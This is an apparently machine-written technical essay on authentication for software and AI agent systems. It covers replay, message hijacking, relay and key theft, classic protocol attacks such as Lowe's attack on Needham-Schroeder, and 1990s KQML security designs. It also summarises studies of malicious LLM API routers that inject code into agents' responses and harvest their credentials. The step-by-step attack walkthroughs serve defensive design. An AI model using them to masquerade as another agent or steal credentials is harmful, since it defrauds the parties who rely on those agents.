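# Credential hijacking and masquerade in agent systems: how authenticated messages are reused and how to prevent it

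## How a message proves who sent it, and how the proof is stolen

A software agent is a program that acts for a person or an organisation and exchanges messages with other programs. Since about 2023, agents have usually been driven by a language model, which takes a goal, chooses which tool or other agent to call, and sends a request. The receiving program has only the data it receives to determine whether the request came from the agent it names. This check is called authentication, and whatever the sender presents for it, such as a token, a certificate or a signature, is a credential.

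Anyone who can copy a message can also copy the credential inside it. A rogue agent, meaning an agent or its operator that tries to pass as another agent, may resend the copy or attach the credential to its own request. If the recipient believes the message came from the legitimate agent, the rogue agent has succeeded in a masquerade. *Secret Agents* (Thirunavukkarasu, Finin and Mayfield, 1995) listed preventing masquerade among the requirements for software agents, and it is a practical concern again because AI agents now buy goods, run code and hand work to one another.

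Authentication establishes who is asking, while authorisation is the separate decision about whether that party may have what it asks for. Rescorla and Korver (2003) warn that designers tend to confuse the two in *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations*, a manual for people who write internet standards. A recipient that misidentifies the sender will usually make the wrong authorisation decision as well, because it looks up the wrong agent's permissions.

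### The running example and the attacker

Suppose a planning agent P does the purchasing for a small firm. It asks a payment agent B to pay 120 euros to a supplier. A rogue agent M sits between them and can read, stop or alter the request, and can resend it any number of times.

M's powers are the standard assumption. Needham and Schroeder (1978), in *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, supposed that an intruder could place a computer on every communication path and there copy or alter parts of messages, replay them or send false ones. They acknowledged that this view might seem extreme but called it "the only safe one" when designing authentication protocols. Twenty-five years later, Rescorla and Korver assumed an attacker with similar powers, who has nearly complete control of the channel and can send data that appear to come from a trusted machine. Many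 real attackers can do less. Some can only listen, but they can still capture a password and log in with it later. A design that is secure against M is also secure against these attackers.

The model assumes that M cannot guess keys or break the encryption, and that M cannot get inside P or B. For AI agents, the second assumption is less safe than the first. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that a coding agent's tools include shell commands and package installation on the developer's own machine. One tampered instruction can therefore put an attacker on the same machine as the agent's keys. Rescorla and Korver consider protection extraordinarily difficult once an attacker controls one end, but say that a good protocol can limit the damage.

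M can also simply swallow the request, and no credential will make it arrive.

### What P can attach to its request

If P sends only the sentence "P asks B to pay 120 euros to account 4471", M can write the same sentence, so P has to add something that M could not have produced.

The first part of the proof is a *digest*, written H(m), which is a short fingerprint that a hash function H computes from a message m. Needham and Schroeder called such a function a "characteristic function" and said that, given a text and its value, it must be hard to find another sensible text with the same value. Changing 120 to 1,200 therefore changes the digest. A digest alone doesn't stop M, who can alter the request and compute a new digest for it, since the function is public.

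A *message authentication code* (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key K that P and B share. P sends m together with MAC(K, m). B recomputes the value from the text it received and compares the two. Without K, M cannot compute a matching value for a changed text. But B also holds K and could have written the message itself, so the MAC convinces only B that P sent it. Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues observed that when more than two agents share a key, any of them can masquerade as any other.

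A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. P keeps a private key and publishes the matching public key. P uses the private key to compute a check value over the message, or in practice usually over its digest, and anyone who has the public key can verify it. Needham and Schroeder point out that a signature requires something the originator can do and the recipient cannot. B can therefore show the signed request to an arbiter if the firm later disputes the payment. B must also be sure that the public key is P's, which is the purpose of a *certificate*, a statement, signed by an authority that B trusts, that this key belongs to this name.

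A valid signature stays valid, and many designs fail to account for this. If P signs a payment request on Monday, B can still verify it on Friday, even if B has already paid. P and B therefore also need evidence that the request is fresh, and there are two common ways to provide it.

One is a *nonce*, a value that a party uses only once. B can send P a random number, say 83127, which P signs together with the request. B rejects an old signature because it contains an old number. This requires an extra exchange of messages and both agents to be reachable at the same time. Alternatively, P can pick the nonce while B keeps a *replay store*, a record of the nonces it has already accepted. This avoids the extra exchange, but B's record grows forever.

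The other device is a *timestamp*. Needham and Schroeder were wary of timestamps because they seem to require a clock that the whole network trusts, and they used them only for mail, where sender and recipient may never be online together. Their scheme works with clocks that roughly agree. The recipient sets an interval T, long enough to cover clock differences and delivery delays, and records the sender and timestamp of every message it receives. It rejects any message that is already recorded or older than T, so it can delete records older than T and keep the list short. Suppose T is five minutes and P's request carries the time 10:00:00. B accepts it two seconds later and records it. If M sends a copy at 10:03, B finds the record and rejects the copy. If M waits until 10:07, B may have deleted the record, but it rejects the copy because the timestamp is too old.

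Most software uses a different sort of credential, the *bearer token*. This is a string that an issuing server gives to P and that P then includes with each request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) set out the use of such tokens for OAuth, a common system for giving one program limited access to another. It defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use without proving that it holds a key. The issuer may well sign the token, which prevents M from extending its lifetime or widening its permissions. But the issuer signs it before P has any payment in mind, so the token doesn't mention 120 euros or account 4471. It also doesn't show whether P or M sent the request.

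### Replay, hijacking, relay and key theft

With these tools on the table, M has four quite different things to try.

*Replay* means sending a captured genuine message again, unchanged. M does not have to understand the message. In an example from Rescorla and Korver, an attacker resends an encrypted order for a credit card purchase or a stock trade without being able to read it, and the transaction happens twice. In the running example, the supplier receives 240 euros. The firm loses 120 euros, though M gains only if M is working with the supplier. A signature over the whole text does not prevent replay, because the text is exactly what P signed, so B has to check that the message is fresh.

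*Message hijacking* means taking the authentication information out of a genuine message and using it in another one. Rescorla and Korver describe a version they call a cut-and-paste attack. The attacker doesn't know the victim's card number, so he waits for the victim to order something and replaces the delivery address with his own, leaving the card number in place. The attack works against B whenever P's proof covers too little of the message. If P's MAC covers the amount and the date but not the account number, M can put in its own account number and the MAC will still verify. If P uses a bearer token, M can change any part of the request, because the token covers none of it.

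The literature does not always distinguish replay from hijacking. *Attacking Authentication Protocols* (1996) defines a "freshness attack" as the reuse of a recorded message, or of a component of one, from an earlier run of a protocol, which covers both. The difference matters for defence because a replay store catches an exact copy of a message but misses a hijacked proof that arrives with a new nonce, unless P computed the proof over the nonce as well.

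*Relay* means passing messages between two honest parties in real time, so that one of them accepts the attacker as the other. P opens a connection to M, believing it is B. At the same time, M opens a connection to B and claims to be P. B sends a nonce as a challenge, M passes it to P, P signs it, and M passes the signature back to B. B now has a valid signature over a nonce it just chose, so it treats M's connection as P's. If B checks identity only at the start, M can then request any payment. If P instead signs each payment request in full, M can deliver or drop the request but cannot change the payee.

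Checking freshness doesn't stop this attack, because everything M passes on is fresh. The US standards institute NIST, in its 2025 authentication guidelines (SP 800-63B-4), does not count hand-typed one-time codes as phishing-resistant, because an impostor can pass the code straight on to the real service. NIST recognises two remedies. In *channel binding*, P signs the challenge together with an identifier of its connection. M's connection to B has a different identifier, so the check fails. In *verifier name binding*, P's answer depends on the authenticated name of the server it is talking to, so an answer made for M's server name doesn't work at B. NIST ranks channel binding as more secure, because name binding fails if M obtains a certificate in B's name.

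In *key theft*, M copies P's private key and no longer needs any of P's messages. M can write its own, with a current timestamp, a new nonce and the right recipient, and sign them. B's verification tests only whether the signer held the key, so it accepts these messages. Binding the signature to more facts does not prevent this.

Defenses against key theft lie outside the message. At its highest assurance level, NIST requires keys that cannot leave protected hardware, which stops M from carrying the key away. Malware on P's machine might still use the hardware to sign something. For people, NIST's guidelines counter this with a deliberate act, such as pressing a button, but that safeguard poorly suits an agent meant to work unattended. Needham and Schroeder saw only one response to a theft, which was to change the key and keep a dated record of the old ones so that an arbiter can still judge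 earlier signatures. Even then, a firm that regrets a payment can claim that a thief signed it.

### Where an encrypted connection stops protecting

Encrypting the connection is a natural defense against most of this. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, hides the messages from M in transit, reveals alterations and lets P check B's certificate. P must actually make that check. Rescorla and Korver describe a tempting shortcut in which the client skips it and proves its own identity by challenge and response inside the encrypted connection. An attacker can then act as the endpoint of the client's encrypted connection, relay the challenge and response between client and server, and read everything sent afterwards.

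Used properly, TLS is a good defence against a stranger on the network, but its protection ends with the connection. Rescorla and Korver distinguish *channel security*, which protects whatever travels through a connection, from *object security*, which protects the message itself wherever it goes. Their example is email. TLS protects a message between two mail servers, but the message is then readable in intermediate files and in the recipient's mailbox, and the recipient cannot verify who gave it to the first server. If the sender signs and encrypts the message itself, it stays protected until the recipient opens it.

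Like email, agent traffic often passes through intermediaries. Many agents reach their language model through an LLM API router, a service that offers several model providers behind one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* explains that such a router, by design, holds every prompt, response, tool input and tool output in readable form, and that the agent cannot tell whether the response it gets is the provider's or a substitute. This is true even if both connections, from agent to router and from router to provider, are perfectly encrypted, because M, here the router, is an endpoint of each.

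Some routers abuse the position. For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) bought access to 28 paid routers and collected 400 free ones. Nine of the 428 (about 2%) injected malicious code into responses. Seventeen (about 4%) touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one used a private key belonging to the researchers to drain cryptocurrency. The sample came from online marketplaces and public communities, so these rates are weak evidence about the large commercial gateways. They may also be too low for the sample itself, because two of the routers used triggers to evade detection. The researchers also set up weakly configured decoys, where 440 sessions of the coding agent Codex exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in a mode that lets it act without asking.

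Jones and Hardt advise against putting a bearer token in a web address because servers are very likely to log the address, and whoever reads the log then has a working token. They also note that in some installations TLS ends at a load balancer, a machine in front of the server that answers the request, so the token may travel unprotected between the two. NIST remarks that a thief can also take a credential on the sender's side, before it enters the protected channel. The thieves who obtained the tokens of the AI chat agent Drift in 2025 did not need to break any encryption to use them.

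A token's recipient can also misuse it. Suppose P uses the same token for B and for a catalogue service run by M. P sends the token to M over a perfectly encrypted connection, and M then presents it to B. Jones and Hardt call this token redirect. Their remedy is to write the *audience*, the recipient the token is meant for, into the token itself. This works only if B checks that field and rejects tokens meant for other recipients.

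### What a proof can cover

All these defences come down to *binding*: computing the proof over particular facts, so that it fails when any of them changes. Abadi and Needham, in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, state the principle behind it as "Every message should say what it means", by which they mean that the interpretation should depend only on the message's content. B should not have to guess from the circumstances for whom P wrote a request, or when. A fully bound version of P's request would carry the proof

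Sign(private key of P; P, B, session, time, nonce, "pay 120 euros to account 4471")

and B would have to compare every one of those values with what it knows, since a signed field that nobody checks stops nothing. The facts are not interchangeable, as the table shows, and each row assumes that M does not have the key. Once M has stolen it, M can fill in all six fields as it pleases.

| Fact the proof covers | In the example | Attack it stops | What M can still try |
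|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 120 euros, account 4471 | Hijacking: the proof fails on a request with another amount or payee | Resend the request unchanged |
| Sender | P | Relabelling: M cannot pass off as P's a message that B or another holder of a shared key wrote | Write P's name itself, if M is one of the holders of that key |
| Recipient | B | Redirection: a second payment agent rejects a request made out to B | Resend the request to B |
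| Session | The connection between P and B | Relay: the proof fails on a connection that M opened | Resend the request within the same session |
| Time | 10:00:00 | Late replay | Resend the request before the time limit runs out |
| Nonce | 83127 | Replay, if B issued the nonce or remembers the ones it has accepted | Relay the message live, while the nonce is still unused |

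## 1978 to 1997: why authentication messages must name their parties

Researchers learned which facts a proof has to cover mostly by breaking published protocols, sometimes their own. Burrows, Abadi and Needham, who published a logic for analysing such protocols in 1990, called protocol design "extremely error prone", even though a typical protocol has only a few messages. The errors were rarely in the encryption. Paulson (2022) explains in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* that analysts assume encryption and hashing are perfect and look for attacks that bypass them.

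The attacker in this work is M from the running example. Researchers call it the Dolev-Yao adversary. According to *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, Dolev and Yao introduced it to formal analysis in 1983. Many analyses also assume that M is a registered user of the network with its own keys, so honest agents sometimes open sessions with M for ordinary reasons.

### The Needham-Schroeder public-key protocol and Lowe's attack

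Needham and Schroeder's 1978 paper contained a protocol by which two agents with public keys could convince each other of their identities. It has seven messages, but four of them only fetch public keys from a server. Write Enc(pkB; x) for x encrypted with B's public key, which anyone can produce and only B can read. Np and Nb are fresh nonces chosen by P and B. The other three messages are:

1. P → B: Enc(pkB; Np, P)
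2. B → P: Enc(pkP; Np, Nb)
3. P → B: Enc(pkB; Nb)

When P receives message 2, it correctly concludes that B is present, because only B could have opened message 1 and found Np. When B receives message 3, it concludes that P is talking to it, because only P could have opened message 2 and found Nb. B's conclusion is unsound, because P may have opened message 2 and then given Nb to somebody else.

In 1995, Gavin Lowe reported an attack that exploits this. Suppose M runs a catalogue service and P opens a session with it, knowing that it is M.

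| Step | Message | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P → M: Enc(pkM; Np, P) | P starts an ordinary session with M |
| 2 | M, posing as P → B: Enc(pkB; Np, P) | M re-encrypts P's nonce for B |
| 3 | B → P, intercepted by M: Enc(pkP; Np, Nb) | B answers the supposed P; M cannot read the answer |
| 4 | M → P: Enc(pkP; Np, Nb) | M forwards the answer unchanged, and it has the form P expects from M |
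| 5 | P → M: Enc(pkM; Nb) | P decrypts the answer and returns Nb to M |
| 6 | M, posing as P → B: Enc(pkB; Nb) | B accepts M as P |

M used P to decrypt a message, without breaking any encryption. M now also knows both nonces, which matters if the agents compute a session key from them. A careful check of M's certificate would have helped in the relay described earlier, where P mistook M for B, but here P has made no mistake that it could detect.

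The repair is to add one name to message 2:

B → P: Enc(pkP; Np, Nb, B)

At step 4, P now finds B's name in a message that should have come from M, and stops. M cannot replace the name because it cannot decrypt the message, and it cannot write a substitute because it does not know Nb.

Lowe showed in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* that a computer could find the attack. FDR is a model checker, a program that searches all possible behaviours of a small system for one that violates a specification. Lowe described one initiator, one responder and the most general intruder he could define. FDR confirmed that P completes a session with B only if B took part. It then found the sequence above, in which B completes a session with P although P never tried to reach B. Such checks typically took less than two minutes. The attack had gone undiscovered for 17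 years, and Burrows, Abadi and Needham had published what Lowe called an incorrect proof of the protocol.

FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol when each side had a single run. Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would imply one on this small system. The proof assumes that M cannot alter an encrypted message without the key. Lowe warned that this assumption fails for some uses of cipher block chaining, a common way of encrypting long messages in pieces, because M may be able to split one encrypted message into several valid ones.

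Blaming P for talking to a criminal would make B's security depend on P being careful, which is a stronger assumption than P being honest, as Paulson (2001) argues in *The Inductive Approach to Verifying Cryptographic Protocols*. The attack also works if P talks to an honest agent whose private key M has stolen. Blaming P seems even harder to justify when P is a purchasing agent, which has to deal with suppliers it has never met. Paulson used a theorem prover to show that, in the original protocol, if Nb comes back to B, P has sent it to someone, but not necessarily to B. Golaszewski, Sherman and colleagues (2025), in *Cryptographic Binding Should Not Be Optional*, found a similar mistake in a current standard for logging in without passwords.

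### Denning and Sacco: a genuine key that is too old

Needham and Schroeder also proposed a protocol for agents without public keys. It relies on a trusted server S, which shares a long-term key KP with P and another, KB, with B. The server creates a session key K for the two of them:

1. P → S: P, B, Np
2. S → P: Enc(KP; Np, B, K, Enc(KB; K, P))
3. P → B: Enc(KB; K, P)
4. B → P: Enc(K; Nb)
5. P → B: Enc(K; Nb + 1)

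Here the package that B receives in message 3 does name P. P adds one to the nonce in message 5 so that its reply differs from message 4. Otherwise M could send message 4 back to B, and B might take it for P's reply.

Denning and Sacco pointed out in 1981 that the protocol fails if M learns an old session key. Suppose M recorded message 3 a year ago and has since found that session's K in a stored file. M sends the old message to B, who opens it and sees P's name and a key that S issued. B then sends a nonce encrypted with K. M knows K, so it answers correctly and B accepts it as P. The correct answer shows that somebody used K a moment ago, but B needed to know that S had issued K recently. Abadi and Needham made it a separate principle that recent use does not make an old key any safer.

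Denning and Sacco fixed this by having the server S put a timestamp T in the package, making it Enc(KB; K, P, T). B rejects the package if T is too old. Alternatively, B can first supply a nonce for S to put in the package, which removes the need for a clock.

Their paper also contained a public-key protocol that left the recipient's name out of the signed message. In it, P chooses a session key K, signs it with a timestamp T, and encrypts the result for the recipient. If Sign(P; x) is x signed by P, then P opens a session with M by sending Enc(pkM; Sign(P; K, T)). M decrypts this, re-encrypts the signed part for B, and sends B Enc(pkB; Sign(P; K, T)). While B still accepts T, B mistakes M for P and may send M confidential data encrypted with K.

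This is message hijacking, even though the signature is valid and the timestamp is fresh. P meant K to be used for talking to M, but the signed text does not include M's name. B might be able to work out P's name from the key that verifies the signature, but nothing in the message shows whom P was addressing. Abadi and Needham's remedy was to put everything P means into the signed part: P's name, the recipient's name, the key and the time.

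### Kerberos: a ticket, an authenticator and a clock

Kerberos, a widely used system for logging in to services on a network, took over the shared-key protocol and replaced its nonces with timestamps. After P has obtained a session key K from the server, it sends B two encrypted items together:

P → B: Enc(KB; T, L, K, P), Enc(K; P, Tp)

The item on the left is the *ticket*, in which the server certifies that K belongs to P from time T for a lifetime L. P cannot read or change the ticket, but can present it to B repeatedly, perhaps over several hours. The item on the right is the *authenticator*, which P makes new each time with its current time Tp. It shows that the sender held K at about that time. If M copies only the ticket, it cannot produce a matching authenticator.

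M can still copy both items and send them again a few seconds later, so B also needs a replay store of accepted authenticators, like the one in Needham and Schroeder's scheme for mail. The authenticator does not cover a payment order that P sends with it, so P has to protect the order separately, for example by computing a MAC over it with K. Otherwise M can change the account number.

The replay store depends on accurate clocks. Abadi and Needham summarise Li Gong's 1992 description of an attack on an agent whose clock runs fast. Suppose P's clock is an hour ahead and P sends a request at 10:00 with the timestamp 11:00. B rejects it because the timestamp is in the future. M keeps a copy and sends it at 11:00, when the timestamp is correct. B's replay store has no record of it because B never accepted the original. By then the request may benefit M more than P, for example because M has taken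 over P's workstation.

A slow clock on B's side is worse, because B may then accept expired tickets. Agents therefore have to fetch the correct time, using a protocol that does not depend on their clocks being correct. Abadi and Needham give an example in which P asks a time server for the time and includes a nonce to recognise the reply. If the nonce is a counter, M can send a request today with the number P will use tomorrow, and save the server's reply. When P makes its request tomorrow, M delivers the saved reply and P sets its clock back a day. The same attack on B would make yesterday's authenticators acceptable again, after B has deleted its records of them.

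Some of the problems Steven Bellovin and Michael Merritt raised in their 1990 critique, *Limitations of the Kerberos Authentication System*, concerned timestamps. Abadi and Needham advised that clocks must differ by much less than the age at which a message expires, and that whatever keeps the clocks correct must be as trustworthy as the rest of the security system. M would therefore also want to control the time server that a payment agent relies on.

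### Otway-Rees: a nonce used as a name

In the protocols so far, a nonce shows that a message is recent. The Otway-Rees protocol of 1987 also uses nonces to identify the parties. Burrows, Abadi and Needham suggested a simplification of it, which Paulson analyses:

1. P → B: Np, P, B, Enc(KP; Np, P, B)
2. B → S: Np, P, B, Enc(KP; Np, P, B), Nb, Enc(KB; Np, P, B)
3. S → B: Np, Enc(KP; Np, K), Enc(KB; Nb, K)
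4. B → P: Np, Enc(KP; Np, K)

The package P finally opens contains Np and the key K, but doesn't mention B. P has to infer that K is for talking to B because it used Np when it wanted to talk to B. In the simplified version, B's nonce Nb is sent unencrypted in message 2. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had thought encrypting it was unnecessary.

Paulson found an attack while trying to prove the protocol correct. P sends message 1 to B, and M intercepts it and records Np. M then contacts P under its own name and asks to set up a key. P responds as the protocol requires, with a message 2 for the server that contains a new nonce in the clear. M intercepts that message too, replaces the new nonce with the old Np, and sends the result to S. The server receives what looks like a normal request for a key between M and P, so it creates K and makes a package for each of them. P's package is Enc(KP; Np,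 K). M now poses as B and sends this package to P as message 4 of the original run. P recognises Np and accepts K as its key for talking to B, although M also holds K.

The server did its job correctly and nobody forged an encrypted package. The attack works because Np ended up in a package about M, while P still took it to stand for B. One repair is to encrypt Nb together with the names in message 2, as the original protocol did. M can then no longer replace it. Abadi and Needham preferred to leave the first two messages unencrypted and put the names where P and B need them:

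S → B: Np, Enc(KP; Np, P, B, K), Enc(KB; Nb, P, B, K)

Paulson's proofs support their claim that this is simpler. The machine proof for the version with names took 53 commands instead of 88. But that version gives P slightly less assurance than the original Otway-Rees protocol, which assured P that B was present. Message 2 is now unencrypted, so M can answer in B's place, and P may finish the protocol when B was never there. M gains little from this because it does not learn K.

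### Abadi and Needham's principles

By 1994 there were enough of these failures for Abadi and Needham to look for what they had in common. Their basic principle is that a message's interpretation should depend only on its content. To test this, the designer writes the meaning of each message as an English sentence and checks that the message contains every element of the sentence. For Denning and Sacco's signed key, the sentence would be "At time T, P states that K is a good key for P and B to use". The protocol included T and K but did not name B, the recipient.

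This leads directly to the principle about names, that when the meaning of a message depends on who a party is, "it is prudent to mention the principal's name explicitly". A principal is any user, process or machine that takes part in a protocol. Lowe's attack, a year later, was perhaps the best-known example of what happens when a message leaves the name out.

Abadi and Needham advise that, even when a message names its parties, the recipient should also be able to tell which protocol it belongs to, which run of that protocol, and which step. Otherwise M may be able to reuse an answer from one exchange as a question in another. A nonce can identify the run, but the designer should decide whether it is meant to show freshness, connect two messages or stand for a name, because a nonce that does one of these may not do the others.

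Another of their principles concerns the order of signing and encrypting. In a protocol from the 1988 version of the X.509 standard, P encrypts some data for B and then signs the whole message, including the encrypted part. M can replace P's signature with its own, even though it cannot read the encrypted part. If that part contains a secret password, B might wrongly conclude that M knows it. The simplest remedy is to sign the secret data before encrypting them. The signed data must still name the recipient. Denning and Sacco's protocol signed before encrypting but failed because it left out that name.

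Abadi and Needham offered their rules as a way to avoid mistakes that kept appearing in print, and called them neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct protocol. Proving that a protocol is safe also requires an exact statement of what it should achieve. The rules take little effort to apply. Designers of software agents began to draw on this body of work in the mid-1990s.

### Lowe's grades of authentication

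"B has authenticated P" can mean several things, and a protocol may achieve one of them without the others. Lowe's *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specification* (1997) ranks them by strength. The notation here is adapted from Wilson, Asplund and Johansson's *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement* to the case where B checks P.

Two events are enough to define the grades. Running(P, B, d) means that P takes part in what it regards as a run with B, using the data d. Commit(B, P, d) means that B finishes a run and accepts that it was with P, using the data d. Each grade states what must be true whenever Commit(B, P, d) occurs.

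| Grade | What must be true | In notation | What M may still achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | P has taken part in the protocol with someone | Running(P, x, e) for some x and e | Pass off P's session with M as a session with B |
| Weak agreement | P has taken part with B | Running(P, B, e) for some e | Change the amount or the account |
| Non-injective agreement | P has taken part with B, and both have the same data | Running(P, B, d) | Make B accept the same run twice |
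| Injective agreement | As above, and B accepts these data only once | Running(P, B, d), and no other Commit event with d | Delay or suppress the request |

Every grade implies the ones above it in the table. Lowe's attack falls between the top two rows because B had aliveness without weak agreement. P was alive, since it decrypted Nb, but it was taking part in a run with M. P and B ended with the same two nonces but disagreed about whom P was talking to, so a check that compared only their data would have passed.

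Injective agreement is the formal version of "no masquerade and no replay". B cannot accept a request as P's unless P ran the protocol with B using the same data, which rules out masquerade and hijacking. B also cannot accept those data a second time, which rules out replay. The data must therefore include something unique to the run, such as a nonce. If the data d were only "120 euros to account 4471", the firm could never make the same payment twice.

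Not every protocol needs this much agreement. Wilson and colleagues point out that an ordinary TLS connection authenticates only the server, which cannot identify the client and so cannot agree with it about names. They define weaker, one-way forms of agreement for such cases. These are not enough for a payment agent, because B must identify whose money it is spending.

The definition covers only the data the designer puts into d. If d contains the amount and a nonce but not the account number, a protocol can satisfy injective agreement while M redirects the money. The definition by itself also doesn't limit how long a message may take. M could hold back P's request on Monday and deliver it on Friday, and B's one acceptance would still match one run by P. Wilson and colleagues show that nonces can also prevent this if they are unique and unpredictable. B would choose a new nonce on Friday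 and require P's proof to include it, so Monday's request would fail.

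## 1995 to 2004: the first security designs for software agents

In the early 1990s, US researchers developed the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) so that agents built by different people could exchange questions, facts and requests. A KQML message begins with a *performative*, a word for the kind of act the sender intends, and continues with named fields. P's request might look like this:

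```
achieve
  :sender    P
  :receiver  B
  :content   "pay 120 euros to account 4471"
```

M can write P's name after `:sender` as easily as P can. According to *Reliability*, a page from a review of KQML by its developers, the KQML community had not properly addressed security. It had not decided whether security belonged in the language or in the underlying connection.

In 1995, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues drew up eleven requirements for a security design after studying the security of encrypted email and of two systems for distributed computing. One requirement was to detect replay. Another was to prevent message hijacking, so that a rogue agent could not "extract the authentication information from an authenticated message" and use it to masquerade. Their design has a different mechanism for each of these two requirements.

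The design also could not rely on synchronised clocks, which had caused trouble in Kerberos. Because KQML agents may take a long time to answer each other, each message had to carry proof of its origin, so that B would not have to question P after receiving it. Some agent protocols from 2025 and 2026 use this idea again.

### The basic and enhanced models

In the basic model, P computes a digest of its message m, encrypts the digest with its *master key* K, and attaches the result:

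P → B: m, Enc(K; H(m))

B decrypts the digest and compares it with one it computes itself. K can be a secret key that P shares with B, or P's private key, in which case the encrypted digest is a digital signature.

The enhanced model adds protection against replay. P first proves its identity in a handshake:

1. P → B: auth-link
2. B → P: auth-challenge, Enc(K; R)
3. P → B: reply, R, Enc(K; N1), Enc(K; KS), Enc(K; digest of this reply)
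4. B → P: reply or error

R is a random string that only a holder of P's key can decrypt. If P uses a key pair, B encrypts R with P's public key. N1 is the *message ID* that P will use in its next message. KS is an optional session key, which P and B can change often and use with a cipher that needs less computation.

P's first request after the handshake carries N1 and a new ID, N2, in encrypted form. After verifying the request, B discards N1 and waits for N2. If M resends the request, B rejects it because B no longer expects N1. B needs no clock, and it stores one ID for each partner instead of a growing list of old nonces.

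The drawback is that messages must arrive reliably and in order. If M drops a single request, B keeps waiting for that request's ID and rejects everything P sends afterwards. M can also hold the request back for a week and then deliver it, since the ID does not expire.

### Testing the design

Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues did not report any attempts to attack their design. The analysis here is original and applies the attacks described earlier to the messages as they specified them.

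Several outcomes depend on which fields the digest covers, but the 1995 paper never lists them. It refers only to a digest of "the message", and adds that this protects the message ID from being reused elsewhere. A programmer might reasonably include every field except the digest itself. But Mayfield and Finin, in *A Security Architecture for Agent Communication Languages*, describe KQML as having three layers, with the names of the sender and recipient in the outermost. A programmer who took "the message" to mean the inner two layers would leave out both names.

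| What M tries | Digest covers the receiver | Digest omits the receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Attach P's digest to a request with a new account number | Fails with a suitable cipher | Fails with a suitable cipher |
| Resend a basic-model request to B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Send that request to a second payment agent, C | Fails | Succeeds if C can verify P's key |
| Relay B's challenge through P | Fails if B checks the digest | Can succeed |
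| Make B decrypt P's session key | Succeeds | Succeeds |

*Moving the digest.* If M attaches P's encrypted digest to a request for account 9999, B computes a different digest and rejects the request, so the design prevents simple hijacking. But encrypting a digest with a shared key is not always as safe as computing a MAC. The paper lets agents choose their algorithms and does not rule out stream ciphers, which combine the text with a secret stream of bits. M can read P's request and compute its digest, so if the agents use a stream cipher, M can work out the bits that encrypted the digest and use them to encrypt the digest of a different request. M then blocks the original and sends its own version.

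If an attacker replays a basic-model message to B, B cannot recognise it as a copy, as Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues acknowledge. If the attacker sends the copy to C instead, the result depends on the key P used. If P signed with a private key, C can verify the signature as well as B can, and C can tell only from the receiver's name that the request was meant for someone else. If P used a secret key that it shares only with B, C cannot verify the digest at all, so the key in effect ties the message to B.

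If P uses a key pair and opens a handshake with M's catalogue service, M can try to pose as P to B by relaying B's challenge. M opens a handshake with B in P's name, receives the challenge and passes it to P, who decrypts R and returns it to M. In the paper, B identifies P by inspecting R, and the digest is mentioned at this step only as evidence for later disputes. If B checks only R, M can write its own reply, choose the session key and pose as P. If B also checks the digest, M has to reuse P's signed reply. B will reject that reply if the digest covers the receiver's name, because P named M as the receiver. If the digest doesn't cover the name, M can replace it with B's, and B will accept the reply as long as B can read the encrypted fields that P prepared for M. The paper doesn't make clear whose key P should use for those fields.

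In the most damaging attack, M gets B to decrypt a session key. This works regardless of the digest, because any agent that receives a challenge decrypts it and returns the result in the clear. Suppose M has recorded step 3 of a handshake between P and B, which contains the encrypted session key Enc(K; KS). M now poses as P and sends B an auth-link-request, a message that asks B to prove its identity. B starts a handshake, and M sends Enc(K; KS) as the challenge. B treats it as an encrypted random string, decrypts it and sends KS back to M. M can obtain the next message ID in the same way. It then writes its own payment request, adds the ID and encrypts the digest with KS, and B accepts the request as P's.

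B would notice only if it could tell a session key from a random string, and the paper doesn't require the two to be distinguishable. A year earlier, Abadi and Needham had warned that a recipient should be able to tell which step of a protocol a message belongs to. Putting a label inside the encrypted challenge would stop this attack, as would returning only a digest of R in the reply.

### The limits that the designers admitted

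Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. A master key shared by several agents is only as safe as those agents are trustworthy. The design also allows for an *authenticator*, an agent that stores the others' keys and can generate new ones. If the authenticator knows an agent's private key, a signature made with that key no longer proves that the agent signed.

An agent can also masquerade as another by registering a key under its name first. In their *Star Wars* example, DarthVader knows that Ben obeys Yoda, and discovers that Yoda has not yet registered a key with the authenticator. DarthVader registers its own key under Yoda's name. Its signatures then verify as Yoda's, because the authenticator gives out that key as Yoda's. Where this risk matters, they advise against using KQML for the first registration.

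Replay protection also fails if P does not know who will receive its message. This was a serious gap for KQML, which relied on *facilitators*, agents that forward a request to whoever can handle it. Finin, Mayfield and Thirunavukkarasu explain in *A Security Architecture for Agent Communication Language* that the facilitator chooses the recipient, so the sender cannot use the enhanced model. P cannot agree on a message ID with an unknown agent or put that agent's name in the digest.

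The design had no means of delegation, by which one agent lets another act for it. In *Secure Knowledge Query Manipulation Language*, Rabi, Finin and colleagues later added delegation certificates and identified agents by their public keys. They had a partial prototype. They also let a group of agents share one security server, but the agents had to give it their secret keys, which would let the server pose as any of them.

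Agents without cryptographic software were supposed to ask a trusted friend to check messages for them. Such an agent cannot verify that the answer comes from its friend, so an attacker could answer in the friend's place. Mayfield and Finin later set this problem aside by assuming that something else, perhaps a firewall, protects the exchange.

Nobody had implemented the 1995 design when its creators published it, so nobody had measured its overhead or observed its failures.

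### Security in the language or in the connection?

In 1997, Mayfield and Finin considered why KQML should deal with security at all if the connection can encrypt and authenticate everything. They expected connections to provide many security features, but argued that agents must also be able to reason about them. Security adds overhead, and not every partner supports every mechanism, so an agent may want to consider both when it decides whom to talk to and what to say.

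They suggested *lazy authentication*, in which an agent accepts a fact without checking its source and asks the source for proof only if the fact later matters. They also proposed marking which steps of a conversation need protection. In a price negotiation, the agents might authenticate the final agreement but not the offers before it.

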